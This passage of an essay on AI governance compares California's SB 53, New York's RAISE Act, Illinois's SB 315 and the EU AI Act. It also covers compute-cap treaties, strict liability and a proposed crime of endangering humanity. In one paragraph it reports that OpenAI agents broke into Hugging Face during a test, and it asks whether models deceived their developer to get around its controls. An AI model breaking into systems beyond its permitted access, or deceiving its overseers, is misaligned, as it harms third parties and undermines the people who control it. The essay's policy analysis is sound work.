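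Finally, blame can shift to users. Several people at the London march in February told Transformer that most people use AI for frivolous things such as making memes, and one musician suggested licensing its legitimate uses. But the people making memes had no part in deciding how to train the next model. Customers' money helps pay for the AI race, so a boycott might put some pressure on a company. Still, campaigners against the tobacco industry avoided shaming smokers because they needed many of them on their side. AI campaigners may have a similar reason to avoid shaming users, since hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots.

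## Laws and proposals that define a wrongful act

Campaigners who accuse a company or a government usually have to argue about causes. Legislators can avoid much of that argument by forbidding a specific act in advance, so that anyone who commits it has done wrong whatever the consequences. Under Britain's drink-driving law, for example, the police need only a test result to prove an offence, whether or not the driver caused a crash. The landmine treaty likewise made laying a mine a violation in itself.

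Such a rule would be useful after the AI break-ins of 2026. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* describes growing calls to hold AI companies legally responsible for what their systems did. But it is hard to prove what people at a company knew or intended, and prosecutors would have much less to prove if the law forbade a particular act.

### How a rule shortens the argument

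A rule that defines a wrongful act needs a duty, a threshold that determines who it applies to, and a way to tell when someone has broken it. Suppose a law requires any company that trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power to have outsiders test it first, and one of the five companies in the earlier example trains such a model without the tests. To penalise the company, a court has to establish how much computing power it used and that no outsider tested the model. If several companies' systems later cause a disaster by interacting, the court does not have to work out which contributed most, because the company had already broken the law by skipping the tests.

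The four tests for a perpetrator also become easier to apply. The threshold identifies the company. Its share in any later disaster no longer matters, because the forbidden act is itself the wrong. The company can hardly claim ignorance of a published law. It could also have arranged the required testing whatever its rivals were doing, so the excuse that someone else would have done the same is weak. That excuse is stronger against a ban on training, because a rival in another country might go ahead.

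Legislators can pass such a rule without deciding whether philosophers are right that exposing people to a risk wrongs them. A company that breaks the rule has at least ignored a decision that elected officials made to protect others.

### What four laws forbid

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was the first American law of this kind. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

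A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and limits the risk of a catastrophe. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

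The law leaves each company to write its own safety rules, so a company that promises very little has few rules it could break. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This would not stop a company from dropping a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but it makes it illegal to do so secretly.

New York's law is mostly the same. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement naming their main owners and a contact person.

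The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, prohibited companies from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That is much closer to what campaigners want to condemn than a missing document. The amended act has no such clause, and California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar one in 2024. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The maximum penalty in California's SB 53 also fell from $10 million to $1 million while it was still a bill, as a California State Assembly committee noted.

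New York's act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. A company could argue this in a lawsuit over a disaster, but the argument would be little help to a company that had never published a framework.

Starting in 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. Failing to arrange the audit is a violation. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

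The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. But if an auditor found that a company had skipped a test it had promised, campaigners would have an outsider's finding that a named company broke a specific rule, which they seldom have. The bill passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Legislators of both parties could vote for it without agreeing that any company was a villain.

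The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that break these rules deliberately or negligently. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

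| Law | Who has the main duties | What breaks the law | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with revenue over $500 million | Publishing no framework, ignoring it, misleading the public, or not reporting an incident within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same, with 72 hours to report, or operating without filing a statement | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
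| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | The same | The same as New York, or failing to have the yearly audit done | The same as New York |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Failing to evaluate a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents or secure it | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

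The American laws leave out some obvious candidates for blame. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones face penalties for failing to do so. An independent start-up with billions from investors but no sales could ignore the duty without facing a fine under these acts. The New York and Illinois laws cover only individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, so a government that trained its own dangerous model would break neither.

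The duty to report is also narrow. In all three states, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the breach would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and outside a test meant to provoke such deception. Lawyers could argue either side of the last condition, because the agents were taking a test, but one of hacking rather than deception. That may be one reason California's suit against OpenAI relied on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

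### Banning the dangerous act

None of these laws limits how powerful a model companies may build. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They could condemn the act without calling anyone guilty of it, since nobody had yet built a superintelligence.

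The institute also had a public opinion survey, which Bryson Gillette had conducted a few weeks earlier. In it, 64 per cent of Americans thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should build it only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. Thirty per cent chose "never". Only 16 per cent wanted companies to develop it in the normal way or as fast as possible. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proved safe, but even more supported slow, heavily regulated development, so the results do not show that people prefer a ban to strict rules.

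Inspectors would struggle to apply a ban on superintelligence, because nobody can tell from the plans for a training run whether it will produce superintelligence. The company may sincerely believe it is making a better assistant. By the time anyone could prove a breach, the ban would have failed. Draft treaties therefore limit how much computing power a developer uses, which inspectors can measure.

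Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide cap of this kind in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a more detailed draft in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and monitor those above 10²². Members would track AI chips, check how their owners used them, and stop research that brought superintelligence closer.

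How easily inspectors could enforce the limit would depend on where the chips were. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many data centres use, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. At that rate, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, a thousand would take about a month, and a hundred thousand would take about seven hours. Inspectors could mostly ignore universities and small firms, but they would have to watch a large company's data centres continuously, because it could break the treaty overnight.

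Governments have accepted numerical limits on dangerous technology before. A threshold gives them a shared definition of a violation, but they can still disagree about whether one has occurred. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Neither had to admit that its earlier tests had been wrong. But seismologists working from far away could only estimate an explosion's force, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on better ways to check compliance.

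### Making developers pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, one of the law professors who commented on OpenAI's liability for the breach, proposes damages instead of a ban. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that developers of advanced AI should be strictly liable for the harm their systems cause. American courts already hold people who blast with explosives strictly liable.

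Ordinary compensation cannot deter a catastrophe, because a company that caused one could not pay for the damage, and courts might not survive to enforce a judgment. Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and he would drop that condition in these cases.

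Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion, which is an expected cost of $200 million. The company can also expect the release to cause two smaller accidents of the same kind, each doing $10 million of damage. If a court adds $100 million to the compensation after each accident, the company can expect to pay the full $200 million on top of compensation for the damage. It would then have a good financial reason to find out how dangerous the model was before releasing it. Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, so that they had the money to pay.

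This would correct a habit seen in the blame experiments, where people hardly punished a gamble that turned out well. But the calculation depends on guesswork, and a jury that put the chance of disaster at one in a million would award a hundred times less. The Supreme Court has also ruled that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and in this example they are ten times as large.

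Strict liability makes companies pay for accidents whether or not they did anything wrong, so it does not define a wrongful act. Once a company has paid, it and the public may consider the matter settled. Victims must also still show whose system hurt them, which would be very difficult if many systems had interacted. Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. Judith Sindell developed cancer after her mother took a drug called DES during pregnancy, and she could not tell which company had made the pills. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed her to recover damages from several manufacturers according to their shares of the market. AI systems are not practically identical, as the pills were, so a careful developer with many customers could fairly object that its market share exaggerated its share of the danger.

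### A crime of endangering humanity

In *Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues for a new international crime called "postericide", defined as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She has written about it mainly in connection with climate change, but her definition would also cover someone who recklessly built an AI system capable of killing nearly everyone.

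Prosecutors could bring a charge before anyone had died. This is essential because an extinction would leave nobody to hold a trial. International criminal courts try individuals, so the accused would be a particular executive or minister. That would suit Keck and Sikkink's advice, but the campaign would still have no victims to show. The crime would also give campaigners a name for the wrong. Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944, and the United Nations adopted a convention against it four years later, but by then the Nazi death camps were widely known.

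The crime fits AI better than climate change in one respect, because one company's system could perhaps bring humanity close to extinction, whereas no single oil executive could. If the danger came from a race or from many interacting systems, though, each defendant could reply that his own conduct would not have been enough to cause it. Prosecutors would also have to show that the accused had recognised the risk. An executive who had publicly put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent would be easier to convict than one who had never mentioned it. The law might therefore lead executives to hide their fears, which would deprive campaigners of some of their best evidence.

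The International Criminal Court could not try anyone for postericide unless its members amended its founding treaty. The United States, China and Russia are not members.

### Numbers and moral anger

A company that publishes its framework late has broken the law, but few people will be furious about it. The figure 10²⁶ means nothing to most voters, and a prohibited training run looks like any other activity in a data centre. This is a serious problem for campaigners who need someone to blame.

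Speeding and drink-driving are both defined by numerical limits. Many drivers cheerfully admit to speeding, but in Britain drink-driving became shameful over several decades, while campaigns showed what drunk drivers had done to their victims. This suggests that people can feel strongly about a numerical limit once they connect it with a harm they can picture. AI campaigners do not yet have such a harm to show. For now they may do better to focus on the part of the American laws that forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Deception helped turn the public against tobacco companies, and people can be angry about a lie without understanding the technology.

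### Limits that go out of date

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better training methods had been halving the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. If that continued, a company could match today's 10²⁶-calculation model two years from now with an eighth of the computing power, about 1.25 × 10²⁵ calculations, and the state laws would not apply to the new model. A limit on training also doesn't cover how many copies of a model a company runs at once, and the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together.

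The laws allow some updating. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, beginning by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The European Commission can change its threshold and can also cover a model below it if the model is capable enough. But any limit that is lowered to keep up with the technology will eventually bind universities and small firms, which would make it more expensive to enforce and less popular.

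### Harm from companies that obey

The production web would probably not break any of these laws. The three state laws define a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a frontier model. People could gradually lose control of an economy without such an incident.

A rule that limits each company's risk also does not limit the total risk. If every company kept its own chance of causing a catastrophe to 1 per cent over ten years, and the chances were independent, five companies would together create a risk of about 4.9 per cent. Fifty would create a risk of about 39.5 per cent, although none had broken the rule. The legislature that had allowed fifty companies to do this would then be most open to blame.

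Governments can address a similar problem in fishing by limiting the total catch and dividing it into quotas. For AI, they could cap the number of companies allowed to train the largest models, or the total computing power available to those companies. A cap would be crude, because nobody can measure a company's risk the way they can weigh a catch. Governments could also appoint an overseer of the kind Thompson recommends to watch how different companies' systems interact.

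### Governments that stay outside

A government cannot break a rule it has not accepted. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Other states have found it difficult to join them. A Utah bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold failed in 2026 after the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

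Congress could also weaken existing rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A weak national rule that replaced stronger ones would make some current violations legal, though the technology companies' case for a single national standard is reasonable, since fifty definitions of a violation would be confusing. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in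 AI," as quoted in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

A large market can sometimes take the place of a treaty. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based, so a Chinese developer that wants European customers must follow them. The rules would not cover a secret military project, because it has no customers.

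A treaty that the United States or China refused to join would not prevent a disaster in that country, but it would make the refusal visible and make it harder for its government to use the AI race as an excuse.
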